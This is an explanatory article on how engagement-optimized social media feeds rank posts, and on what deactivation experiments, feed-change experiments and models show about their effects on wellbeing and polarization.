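# What social media deactivation and feed-change experiments show about the harms of engagement optimization

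## How engagement-ranked feeds work and how experiments measure their effects

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram or X (formerly Twitter). On the large platforms, a machine-learning system called the ranking algorithm chooses and orders those posts, mostly by predicting what each user will click, like, comment on, share or keep watching. This practice is called engagement optimization. Critics say it harms people's wellbeing and distorts their political beliefs, since a post can hold attention without doing the reader any good. Researchers have tested these claims mainly by paying randomly chosen users to leave a platform for a while, or by changing what the feed shows to users who stay.

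In this debate, "AI" mostly means the ranking algorithm, not chatbots. *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026 by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term for a group of machine-learning models that together select and order posts.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

A feed starts with a pool of candidate posts. For the part of the feed that comes from a user's own connections, Facebook gathers posts from friends, Pages and groups, removes those flagged for breaking its rules, and uses a lightweight model to narrow the rest to about 500. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the company's published code back from the displayed feed and found that the main "For You" timeline starts with about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests select the rest from strangers' posts.

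Separate models then predict the different ways the user might respond to each remaining post. Meta says Facebook's feed uses more than 100 of these models. Among other things, they estimate how likely the user is to comment on, share or hide the post, and how long the user will watch a video. The inputs are mostly records of past behavior, such as how often the user has interacted with the friend who posted or how long they have looked at photos.

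The ranking algorithm then turns the predictions into one number per post:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of action)

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, gives Instagram's scoring rule as s(c) = Σ w_j p_j(c), where c is a candidate post, p_j(c) is the prediction for action j, and w_j is the weight on that action. Posts with higher scores appear higher up. Some predictions are amounts, such as expected seconds of viewing, and the formula in daily use also multiplies some groups of terms.

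A lot depends on the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that X's weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet (passing a post on to one's own followers) and 0.5 for a like. Take two invented posts and, for simplicity, only those three actions:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
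|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 2% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Post B | 30% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

With the 2023 weights, post A scores (0.5 × 0.10) + (1.0 × 0.02) + (13.5 × 0.02) = 0.34 and easily outranks post B, mostly because of its 2 percent chance of a reply. In August 2026 X published weights that cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, and that change alone puts post B ahead. Such swaps are probably uncommon. When Li and Gao put the new weights into a simulation of X, the order of posts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order).

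A feed's ranking model predicts whether a user will reply to a post, and the company decides how much a reply should count. Chen and colleagues explain that Meta tunes these weights at Instagram by running live tests and comparing the results on a few main measures. Their paper describes sessions and daily active users as the core measures of whether people visit and come back.

These systems don't rank posts by engagement alone. Facebook also surveys users on whether a post was "worth your time", predicts their answers for other posts, and pushes down content that its models class as problematic. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that X's formula that year gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". Facebook adds ads and recommended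 posts after it has ranked the posts from a user's connections, so this scoring step doesn't cover everything in the feed.

A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, and needs no predictions. Facebook offers one under a "Following" tab, and European Union law requires the largest platforms to provide at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. On Facebook, switching to the chronological feed changes the order of posts and also removes recommended posts from strangers. Any feed sorted by time gives the most space to the accounts that post most often. A chronological feed therefore has its own biases and is a poor stand-in for a feed that has no influence on users.

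Reading a platform's code can't establish how its ranked feed affects people. Narayanan pointed out that X could not release its trained models without violating users' privacy, so outsiders could not run them. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where X's public code depends on something missing from the release, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The system became even harder to inspect in 2025, when X added its language model, Grok. Even a complete copy of the formula would not show how the feed affects anyone's mood or politics, so researchers have to change what people see and ask them how they are.

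### Leaving the platform and changing the feed

In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay randomly chosen users to switch off an account for a set period. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest one up to that time, which ran before the 2020 US presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A random 27 percent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The other 73 percent, the control group, could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so everyone in the study had agreed to switch off an account for money. Both groups later answered the same survey, and the difference between their answers measures the effect of five extra weeks away.

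Deactivation experiments measure the effect of having the platform at all, compared with whatever people do instead. Deactivation removes friends' posts, news, ads and the engagement-ranking algorithm together, so if people feel better afterwards, we can't tell which of these was responsible. A result near zero is just as hard to interpret, because the harm from the ranking algorithm and the benefit of contact with friends could cancel out.

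What people do instead of using the platform also matters. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for some participants and found that deactivating Facebook cut time on Facebook by 37 minutes a day but total time on all apps by only 9. Most of the freed time went to other apps, which researchers call substitution. Some of those apps presumably also rank their feeds for engagement.

In a feed-change experiment, people stay on the platform with the same accounts and friends, but researchers change what the feed shows for a randomly chosen group. This is much easier with the platform's cooperation. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports experiments in which researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment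 on 23,377 Facebook users during the same election, in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

Researchers outside the platforms can also run such experiments, using a browser extension. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how the extension intercepts posts as the page loads, a model scores them by a standard the researchers choose, and the browser displays them in the new order. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment that used this method on 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A large language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up or down in the feed.

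Feed changes come much closer to testing the ranking algorithm, but they don't isolate it perfectly. An extension can only rearrange posts that the platform has already selected. If the platform selected them for engagement, the experiment may only compare two orderings of high-engagement posts. Switching to a chronological feed avoids this problem, but it changes more than the order of posts. In the 2020 experiment, it also substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms and raised the amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw. An effect on attitudes could therefore come from the new order, the new mix of posts, or less scrolling.

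Both designs also usually change things for one person at a time. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, uses the statistical term "estimand" for the quantity a study sets out to estimate. In most published trials, the estimand is the effect of one person quitting while their friends carry on as before, which leaves out most spillovers between people.

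### Reading the numbers

Random assignment uses chance to decide who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance. The Facebook users assigned to the long deactivation started out in a worse emotional state than the control group, and Allcott and colleagues adjusted for people's starting answers. Random assignment also doesn't make volunteers typical, and fewer than one percent of the people Meta invited completed the study.

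Preregistration means that researchers file their outcomes and methods before they see the results, which makes it hard to pick out the most striking finding afterwards. This matters when surveys measure many outcomes. A result is usually called statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if the true effect were zero. Allcott and colleagues had 61 main outcomes, including political beliefs and voting. If none had truly changed, about three would be expected to pass the threshold by chance, so the team also reported figures corrected for the number of tests.

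Most outcomes are survey answers. To measure affective polarization, researchers often use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. The gap can shrink because people feel warmer towards the other party or cooler towards their own, so the two ratings are worth checking separately.

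Researchers often measure wellbeing by combining several questions into an index, because any single answer is noisy. Allcott and colleagues asked people how much of the time in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, with five possible answers from "never" (0) to "all of the time" (4). They put the three items on a common scale, reversed the two negative ones so that higher always meant better, and averaged them. An index like this can hide differences between its items.

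Surveys use different scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on an outcome. Deactivating Facebook improved the emotional state index by 0.060 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person at the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. On the raw scale, happiness rose by an average of 0.053 points, which could mean that about 5 people in 100 moved up by one answer, say from "sometimes" to "often", and nobody else changed, or that everyone improved very slightly.

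Compliance, the degree to which people stick to their assignment, was high but incomplete here. On a typical day, 15 to 20 percent of the deactivation groups used the platform anyway, compared with about 90 percent of the control groups. The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone assigned to the change with everyone not assigned to it, whether or not they complied. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who give up early may differ from people who hold out, but it understates the effect of actually leaving. The 0.060 SD for Facebook is an estimate of that effect among people whom the payment persuaded to leave. Allcott and colleagues in effect divided the intention-to-treat effect by 0.871, their measure of how much more the deactivation group cut its use than the control group did. The intention-to-treat effect was therefore about 0.052 SD. The gap between the two figures is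 larger in trials where more people give up.

A 95 percent confidence interval shows the uncertainty around an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true effect. On the anxiety question alone, Facebook deactivation produced an estimated reduction of 0.028 SD, with a p-value of 0.110, which implies an interval from about −0.01 to 0.06 SD. The interval includes zero, so the study found no detectable effect on anxiety. But it also extends to a reduction of 0.06 SD, which is as large as the improvement in the whole index, so the result doesn't show that leaving Facebook has no effect on anxiety. The data do count strongly against a big effect, such as 0.2 SD.

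The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of participants, as does statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Allcott and colleagues compare their result with a 2020 trial by Mosquera and colleagues, which estimated an improvement of 0.02 SD from a week without Facebook among 151 people. A simple comparison of two equal groups drawn from 151 people gives an interval of about 0.32 SD either side of the estimate, so a trial of that size provides almost no evidence about an effect of 0.06 SD.

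Small effects take large samples to detect, because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial that paid people to stay off chatbots, recruited 625 participants to detect an effect of 0.3 SD. Detecting an effect one fifth as large, 0.06 SD, would take about 25 times as many people, or more than 15,000. Few studies of social media come near that size, and a null result from a small one is weak evidence of safety. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found no measurable change, and that result deserves more weight because the study had 23,377 users and its estimates were precise.

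## Why ranking for engagement is expected to cause harm

The argument that engagement optimization harms people has three steps. Ranking changes what people see (exposure), what they see changes how they feel or what they believe (influence), and those individual changes add up or pass from one person to another (spread). Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. A ranking algorithm could fill feeds with angry posts without making anyone angry for longer than a minute. Spread could make a whole country more hostile even if switching one person's feed had no measurable effect on that person.

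### What clicks leave out

Platforms infer what people want mostly from what they do. This relies on the assumption that people want what they choose, which economists call revealed preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that the assumption fails for feeds, and that it would cause problems even at a company that cared only about its users' happiness. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after watching a guest empty it, though the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

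In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user has two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the post on the screen. System 2 looks ahead, and its preferences represent what the user really wants. With probability p, a post appeals to system 1 and the user goes on to the next post without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 gets an average value v from each post while it is still interested, and after each post it stays interested with probability q. For each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing.

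While system 2 is interested, which lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, the user gains v − W per post. After that the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to hook system 1. This takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, suppose W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and p = 0. The user reads 10 posts and gets a benefit of 5. If the company then finds content that is harder to stop reading, and p rises to 0.8, sessions grow to 14 posts but the benefit falls to 1. If the company had instead found content that kept system 2 interested for 14 posts, sessions would be just as long and the benefit would be 7. A company that looks only at session length can't tell these cases apart. As p rises, engagement climbs steadily until p passes about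 0.83, when the benefit turns negative, the user quits and engagement drops to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues accept that engagement can sometimes be a useful guide. Posts that are hard to put down may also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point.

In their model, System 2 foresees the overuse and opens the app only if the visit is worthwhile on balance. Taken literally, this implies that deactivation experiments, which pay people to leave, should never make them better off on average, even if a different ranking would serve them much better. If people do feel better after leaving, the model needs another assumption, such as that users misjudge what the app does for them.

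The same conflict can arise between two posts. Suppose a platform predicts both whether a user will click on a post and how they would answer if asked whether they want to see more like it (yes = 1, indifferent = 0, no = −1). Post A is a stranger's insult aimed at the party the user opposes. It has a 12 percent chance of a click, but the user would probably say no to more like it, and the predicted answer averages −0.2. Post B is a friend's account of starting a new job, with a 6 percent chance of a click and a predicted answer of 0.5. Ranking by predicted clicks puts post A first. If the platform adds one tenth of the predicted answer to each score, post A gets 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.10 and post B gets 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, so post B ranks first.

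This is hard in practice because few people answer surveys and their answers are difficult to predict. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that one platform's predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the actual answers.

### Routes from engagement to harm

Hostility towards political opponents is probably the best-documented way that ranking for engagement could cause harm. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analysed Facebook and Twitter posts and found that people shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't tell how much the platforms' algorithms had contributed. Popular accounts might also post worse material. *Divergent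 patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) avoided that problem by comparing posts by the same user. Across more than 10 million posts on seven platforms, a user's links to lower-quality news drew more engagement than their links to better news. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment that provides causal evidence for toxic posts. If people react more to hostile posts, an algorithm that ranks by predicted reactions will move those posts up, even if nobody at the company intended to promote hostility.

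Creators can see which posts do well and make more of them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2019 that administrators outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups aimed at African American, Christian and Native American users. Their main tactic was to copy and repost content that had already drawn high engagement. Creators' response to ranking is a problem for experiments, because someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts that others wrote with the ranking in mind.

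A common worry about wellbeing is that engagement ranking leads people to compare themselves with others. People tend to post their flattering moments, and if those posts get likes, engagement ranking will show more of them. Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence on this. In an internal Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2 percent and had no effect on general wellbeing. But the study didn't change the ranking, so it doesn't directly test the claim.

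Use can also become habitual. Engagement ranking clearly increases use. When Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the platform was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. More use isn't harmful in itself, though. Kleinberg and colleagues model how a single session can run too long, and they distinguish this from addiction, in which past use changes how a person feels both with and without the substance. To claim that feeds create a lasting habit, one must also assume that scrolling today makes people want to scroll more tomorrow.

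### A model of ranking and polarization

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models how clicks and rankings influence each other. Each user and news article has a position on a five-point scale from −2 (extreme left) to 2 (extreme right). Ten articles about the same event form a ranked list, and users arrive one at a time.

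Each user clicks on one article. The probability of choosing a given article is proportional to

β^(10 − r) × C

where r is the article's place in the list and C is the tendency of users with that political position to pick articles with the article's position. If β is above 1, articles near the top get more clicks. After clicking, the user may also "highlight" the article by liking or sharing it, and the model assumes that people with extreme views do this more often.

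The ranking then updates before the next user arrives, and more popular articles move up. A click alone adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η points, so η is the reward for active engagement. Left, center and right users can each have their own list. A click from outside a group counts (1 − λ) times as much in that group's list as a click from inside it, so λ measures personalization. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 only a group's own members affect its list.

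D'Ignazi and colleagues tested the assumptions about behavior on 432 people who saw lists of articles in random order. They estimated β at 1.09, which makes the top article about 2.2 times as likely to get a click as the tenth, other things equal. Centrists picked articles that matched their own position about twice as often as expected by chance, and people at the extremes did so about 1.5 times as often. People at the extremes liked or shared about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for everyone else.

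Those modest differences are enough to start a feedback loop. With η = 0, everyone's clicks count equally. With η = 100, a click from someone who highlights half the time adds 51 points on average, while a click from someone who highlights 35 percent of the time adds 36. A click from someone with extreme views therefore counts about 1.4 times as much in the ranking. If personalization also removes the other side's clicks, the articles favored by people with extreme views rise within their group's list. Moderates in the group then click on those articles more because they are near the top, which pushes them higher.

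In simulations, raising either η or λ made the clicked articles more extreme and widened the gap between what left and right users clicked. Personalization widened the gap more. The team then ran the loop with 1,534 people, comparing lists that had neither feature with lists that had both at full strength (λ = 1, η = 100). With both features on, left and right users clicked about 20 percent more on extreme articles from their own side and 15 to 20 percent less on centrist ones. Centrists' clicks didn't change significantly.

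The experiment is decent evidence about exposure, but its setting favored the theory. All four topics were divisive (immigration, vaccination, gender policies and climate change), and everyone had to click on something. Each condition had only three separate lists per topic, too few for a significance test that treats each list as one observation. The experiment also changed personalization and the engagement reward together, so only the simulations separate their effects. It measured clicks, not attitudes. Under the model, amplification should be weaker where engagement is less concentrated among people with extreme views, and D'Ignazi and colleagues suggest checking this on platforms such as Bluesky.

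The loop could also spread harm, because each person's clicks change the list that the next person sees. Someone who leaves alone escapes the ranking but does little to change it for anyone else. In *Ranking for engagement* (2026), Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio discuss an "engagement tax" on social interactions, meant to change what platforms gain from ranking this way. Their theoretical model has a similar feedback loop, and personalization increases polarization there too. Germano and Gómez also worked on the D'Ignazi study, so the two papers aren't fully independent.

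### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested exposure on a real platform. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users, whose browsers collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had chosen for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, judging what emotions the tweet's author was expressing and reporting how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the leaning, whether the tweet was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side. Some people took part more than once, so the study had 1,730 usable responses.

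The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological feeds, in SD. A positive number means more in the ranked feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | 0.24 | – |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | – |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | – |
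| Reader's feelings about their own side | 0.08 | – |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also expressed more sadness (0.22 SD) and anxiety (0.23 SD). Readers felt happier (0.12 SD) with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted the increase in happiness but expected the other three emotions to decrease, since people presumably return to apps that make them feel good. All the significant results remained significant after a correction for testing 26 outcomes, and the pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

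People's stated preferences only partly fit the preference-conflict theory. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the algorithm wasn't simply showing them tweets they didn't want. But they liked the political tweets it selected less than those in the chronological feed, and the amplified anger was strongest in political tweets.

The −0.17 SD figure describes how people said individual tweets made them feel right after reading them, so it does not measure polarization. The unit is the standard deviation, across people, of their average ratings of chronological tweets. An equal change on a feeling thermometer a month later would be a much bigger finding. Non-political tweets counted as zero on the hostility and partisanship questions, so the gaps on those questions could partly reflect a different number of political tweets in the ranked feed. The participants were also younger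 and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side. The share of political tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. So asking people what they want might make feeds more pleasant without making them less one-sided, although the test was narrow, with only about 20 tweets to choose from. People also find it hard to say what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, built custom feeds from users' own descriptions and then from interviews that a language model conducted. Of the people interviewed, 48 percent preferred the feed based on the interview and 29 percent preferred the one based on their own description.

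Replies may explain part of the mismatch, according to newer data from X. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users in 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to their feeds. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their own values (an average correlation of 0.30). The ranking tended to amplify values slightly opposed to the user's own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). Users' likes and reposts mostly fit their values, but their replies fit much less well, perhaps because people reply to argue. Because X weights replies heavily, a user who argues with a post may get more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues note that nobody has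 tested this explanation causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

### What platforms have learned

Cunningham and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Much of what they report rests on private company data that outsiders can't check, though some of it has leaked or been made public. Platforms agreed that engagement ranking keeps people coming back, but also reported that adding other signals, such as ratings of a post's quality, can bring people back even more.

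That benefit can take a long time to appear. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was 0.5 percent lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook ran the reverse test by removing some quality signals for a random group of users. After a month they were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. These results support an argument in Lawfare, by people who have worked at and studied large platforms, that a company that wants to last has to care about more than engagement. They also mean a company that judges changes by one- or two-week tests could easily pick the wrong one.

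Quality signals also complicate the exposure prediction. Users in Twitter's long-term chronological group saw about 8 percent more "marginally abusive" posts than users with the ranked feed. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this difference in the context of the quality filters built into the ranking.

Companies have mostly found that ranking influences users less than the theory predicts. Ranking changes often affect whether people report specific bad experiences, such as bullying, but they typically move broad outcomes like wellbeing or polarization by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A 2018 Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users who had a major ranking change and users who had gone without it for six months.

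Simple arithmetic makes such small numbers less surprising. Suppose a feed with 1 SD more hostility made people 0.2 SD colder towards the other party, which would be a strong response. A ranking that added 0.24 SD of hostility, as in the Twitter audit, would change attitudes by only 0.24 × 0.2, or about 0.05 SD. Cunningham and colleagues warn against treating null results as proof that platforms do no harm, because publishers say they respond to ranking changes in ways that experiments on individual users don't capture.

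### Predictions and how to test them

| Link | Prediction | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Engagement ranking shows people more hostile posts than a chronological feed does | Randomly switch users between the two feeds and record what they see |
| Exposure | Ranking by what people say they want makes them more satisfied, even if they scroll less | Rerank feeds using survey answers, and measure both satisfaction and time spent |
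| Influence | Seeing fewer hostile posts reduces affective polarization | Move hostile posts down the feed and leave the rest as it was |
| Influence | Less comparison and overuse improves wellbeing | Deactivation experiment, though it removes the platform's benefits too |
| Influence | Time away weakens the habit | Deactivation experiment that tracks use after the payments stop |
| Spread | Effects are larger when everyone changes at once | Randomly assign whole schools, towns or friend groups |
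| Spread | Creators post less hostile material when hostility no longer brings them an audience | Change the ranking for a whole community and track what its members post |

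## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram: effects on wellbeing

The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow helped lead the two main projects that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram and asked how they felt afterwards. The first ran before the 2018 US midterm elections and covered only Facebook, while the second ran before the 2020 presidential election and included Instagram. In both, people who left felt slightly better on average, though critics and defenders of the research disagree about how much the improvement matters.

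### The 2018 Facebook experiment

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited about 2,700 Facebook users and asked each of them for the smallest payment they would take to deactivate their account for four weeks (their "willingness to accept"). So that users would gain nothing by exaggerating, a computer made each of them an offer that did not depend on the price they had named. If the offer was at least as high as that price, the user deactivated their account and received the full offer. Otherwise, they kept Facebook and got nothing.

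Someone who would leave Facebook for $80, but no less, does best to answer $80. If they say $120 and the offer is $102, they miss a deal that would have left them $22 better off. If they say $50 and the offer is $60, they have to leave for $20 less than Facebook is worth to them.

The median price was $100. To measure the effects of leaving, the researchers focused on the roughly 60 percent of users whose price was below $102. They compared those randomly offered $102 with those who received no money. They checked compliance by looking at public profile pages, which disappear when an account is deactivated. More than 90 percent of the paid group complied.

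After four weeks, the people who had left scored 0.09 SD higher on an index of subjective wellbeing, which included questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. The team also texted people during the trial to ask how they felt at that moment. Those who had left reported feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leaving freed about an hour a day. People said they spent more time offline, watching TV alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other online activities. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

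Several weeks after the trial ended, people who had been paid to leave Facebook still reported using the app about 22 percent less than the control group did. This is consistent with time away weakening a habit, although some people may have discovered that they didn't miss Facebook much.

### Why people wanted money to feel better

The typical user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, even though the people who gave it up felt better. Someone who cared only about their mood and correctly judged Facebook's effect on it would have given it up for free.

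One explanation is that habit leads people to overestimate how much they would miss Facebook. Allcott and colleagues found some support for this in the 2018 trial. After a month off Facebook, participants lowered the price they wanted for staying off longer by up to 14 percent. The researchers concluded that standard measures may overstate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. But participants still wanted most of the original price. If habit and misjudgment explain that remaining amount, a month wasn't long enough to correct them.

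Another explanation is that Facebook is useful in ways that don't show up in mood. *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers a simple model in which people accept "a very modest annoyance" in return for practical benefits such as staying in touch with friends. On this view there is no puzzle, because someone can reasonably put up with feeling slightly worse to hear about events or follow the news. The loss of news knowledge in the 2018 experiment fits this explanation. But almost any price people asked for leaving Facebook would fit it too, unless someone measures the practical benefits separately.

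People may also fear missing out. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. By the standard measure, the students valued the apps, but the value turned negative once the researchers counted the harm to people who don't use them. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) gave social exclusion as an example of this harm in an earlier draft.

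Both results can be true, as an invented example shows. Compared with a world without Instagram, a student is $10 worse off if everyone uses it, including her, and $60 worse off if everyone uses it except her, because she misses the plans her friends make there. She would then want $50 to quit by herself, but would pay up to $10 to have the app disappear for everyone. Her price for quitting mostly measures how bad it is to be the only one without the app.

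This explains why people asked for so much money to leave better than it explains why their mood improved. People in the deactivation experiments left while their friends stayed, so exclusion should have made them feel worse. Perhaps they overestimated how bad exclusion would be, or perhaps a few weeks is too short for friends to stop including someone. The three explanations could all be partly right, and we can't tell from the mood results how much each contributes.

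The prices also limit which users the results cover. The 2018 comparison left out anyone who wanted more than $102 for four weeks, or about $25 a week, and the 2020 trial used nearly the same limit. People who wanted more might benefit most from the platform, in which case the average effect on all users could be smaller than the trials found. They might instead have the strongest habit, in which case it could be larger.

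### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The second project was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It compared leaving the platform for six weeks with leaving for one week. Allcott and colleagues published the final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in November 2026, with the same main estimates as the 2025 working paper.

People could still use Meta's messaging services, Messenger and WhatsApp. Those who left Facebook lost the feed but could still write to friends, so the trial is a slightly better test of the feed than a complete break from Meta's services would have been.

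The table shows how leaving changed people's answers in November, just after the election. Positive numbers mean that people felt better.

| Outcome | Facebook (SD) | p-value | Instagram (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional state index | 0.060 | below 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.016 |
| More happiness | 0.064 | below 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.030 |
| Less depression | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.156 |
| Less anxiety | 0.028 | 0.110 | 0.024 | 0.205 |

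The published figures imply 95 percent confidence intervals for the effect on the index of about 0.03 to 0.09 SD for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 SD for Instagram. Both intervals exclude zero and an average effect as large as 0.1 SD.

The Instagram result is weaker than it looks in the table. Adjusting for all 61 main outcomes raises its value to 0.139, above the 0.05 threshold the team set in advance. The adjusted value for Facebook is 0.002. Most of the 61 outcomes concern politics, and Allcott and colleagues point out that the unadjusted figure may be more relevant to readers interested in emotional state from the start. That is reasonable, but the Instagram finding still needs a second trial much more than the Facebook finding does.

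Dropout could also have affected the results, since the people who left the platforms were about two percentage points more likely than the control group to complete the final survey. In the team's worst-case estimates, the improvement in the Facebook index stayed above zero, but the improvement in the Instagram index did not.

People in the deactivation group could earn $125 more than people in the control group, and the prospect of that money might have cheered some of them up. The study's design can't separate this effect from the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram.

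Election stress might also have made the benefit unusually large. The control groups felt 0.07 to 0.09 SD worse around the election than in September or December, so leaving offset about half or more of that dip. If political posts were the cause, politically active people should have gained more from leaving. Their estimated gains were larger on both platforms, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only about 6 percent of what people viewed on Facebook in 2020 was political.

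### Who gained most

Facebook users aged 35 and over gained more from leaving than younger users (p = 0.046 for the difference). On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 gained the most, at 0.111 SD (p = 0.002, which implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.18 SD). The estimates for young men, older women and older men were less than half as large, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The Instagram result is consistent with the common worry that the app harms young women, perhaps because they compare their looks and lives with other people's, but the Facebook result doesn't fit the broader idea that young people are the most vulnerable.

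These subgroup findings are exploratory, meaning that the team did not register the groups for this purpose. It made at least nine such comparisons across the two platforms and did not correct for the number. Nine independent tests would have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 even if there were no real differences. The evidence for a gain among young women is fairly strong on its own, and its p-value would stay below 0.05 after a simple correction for the eight age-and-gender groups (0.002 × 8 = 0.016). The evidence that they gained more than other Instagram users is weaker (p = 0.062).

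Heavy users did not benefit detectably more than light users on either platform. This is some evidence against the idea that each extra minute in the feed does more harm, although the subgroup estimates were imprecise. People who started in a worse emotional state also did not benefit detectably more, whereas in the 2018 trial they did.

### Where the time went

The 2018 team had to rely on people's own accounts of how they spent the freed time. In 2020, over a quarter of the participants let the researchers track their phones, and the results were quite different. Leaving Instagram cut its use by 20 minutes a day but didn't detectably change total time on apps. People who left Facebook spent only about a quarter of the freed time away from apps.

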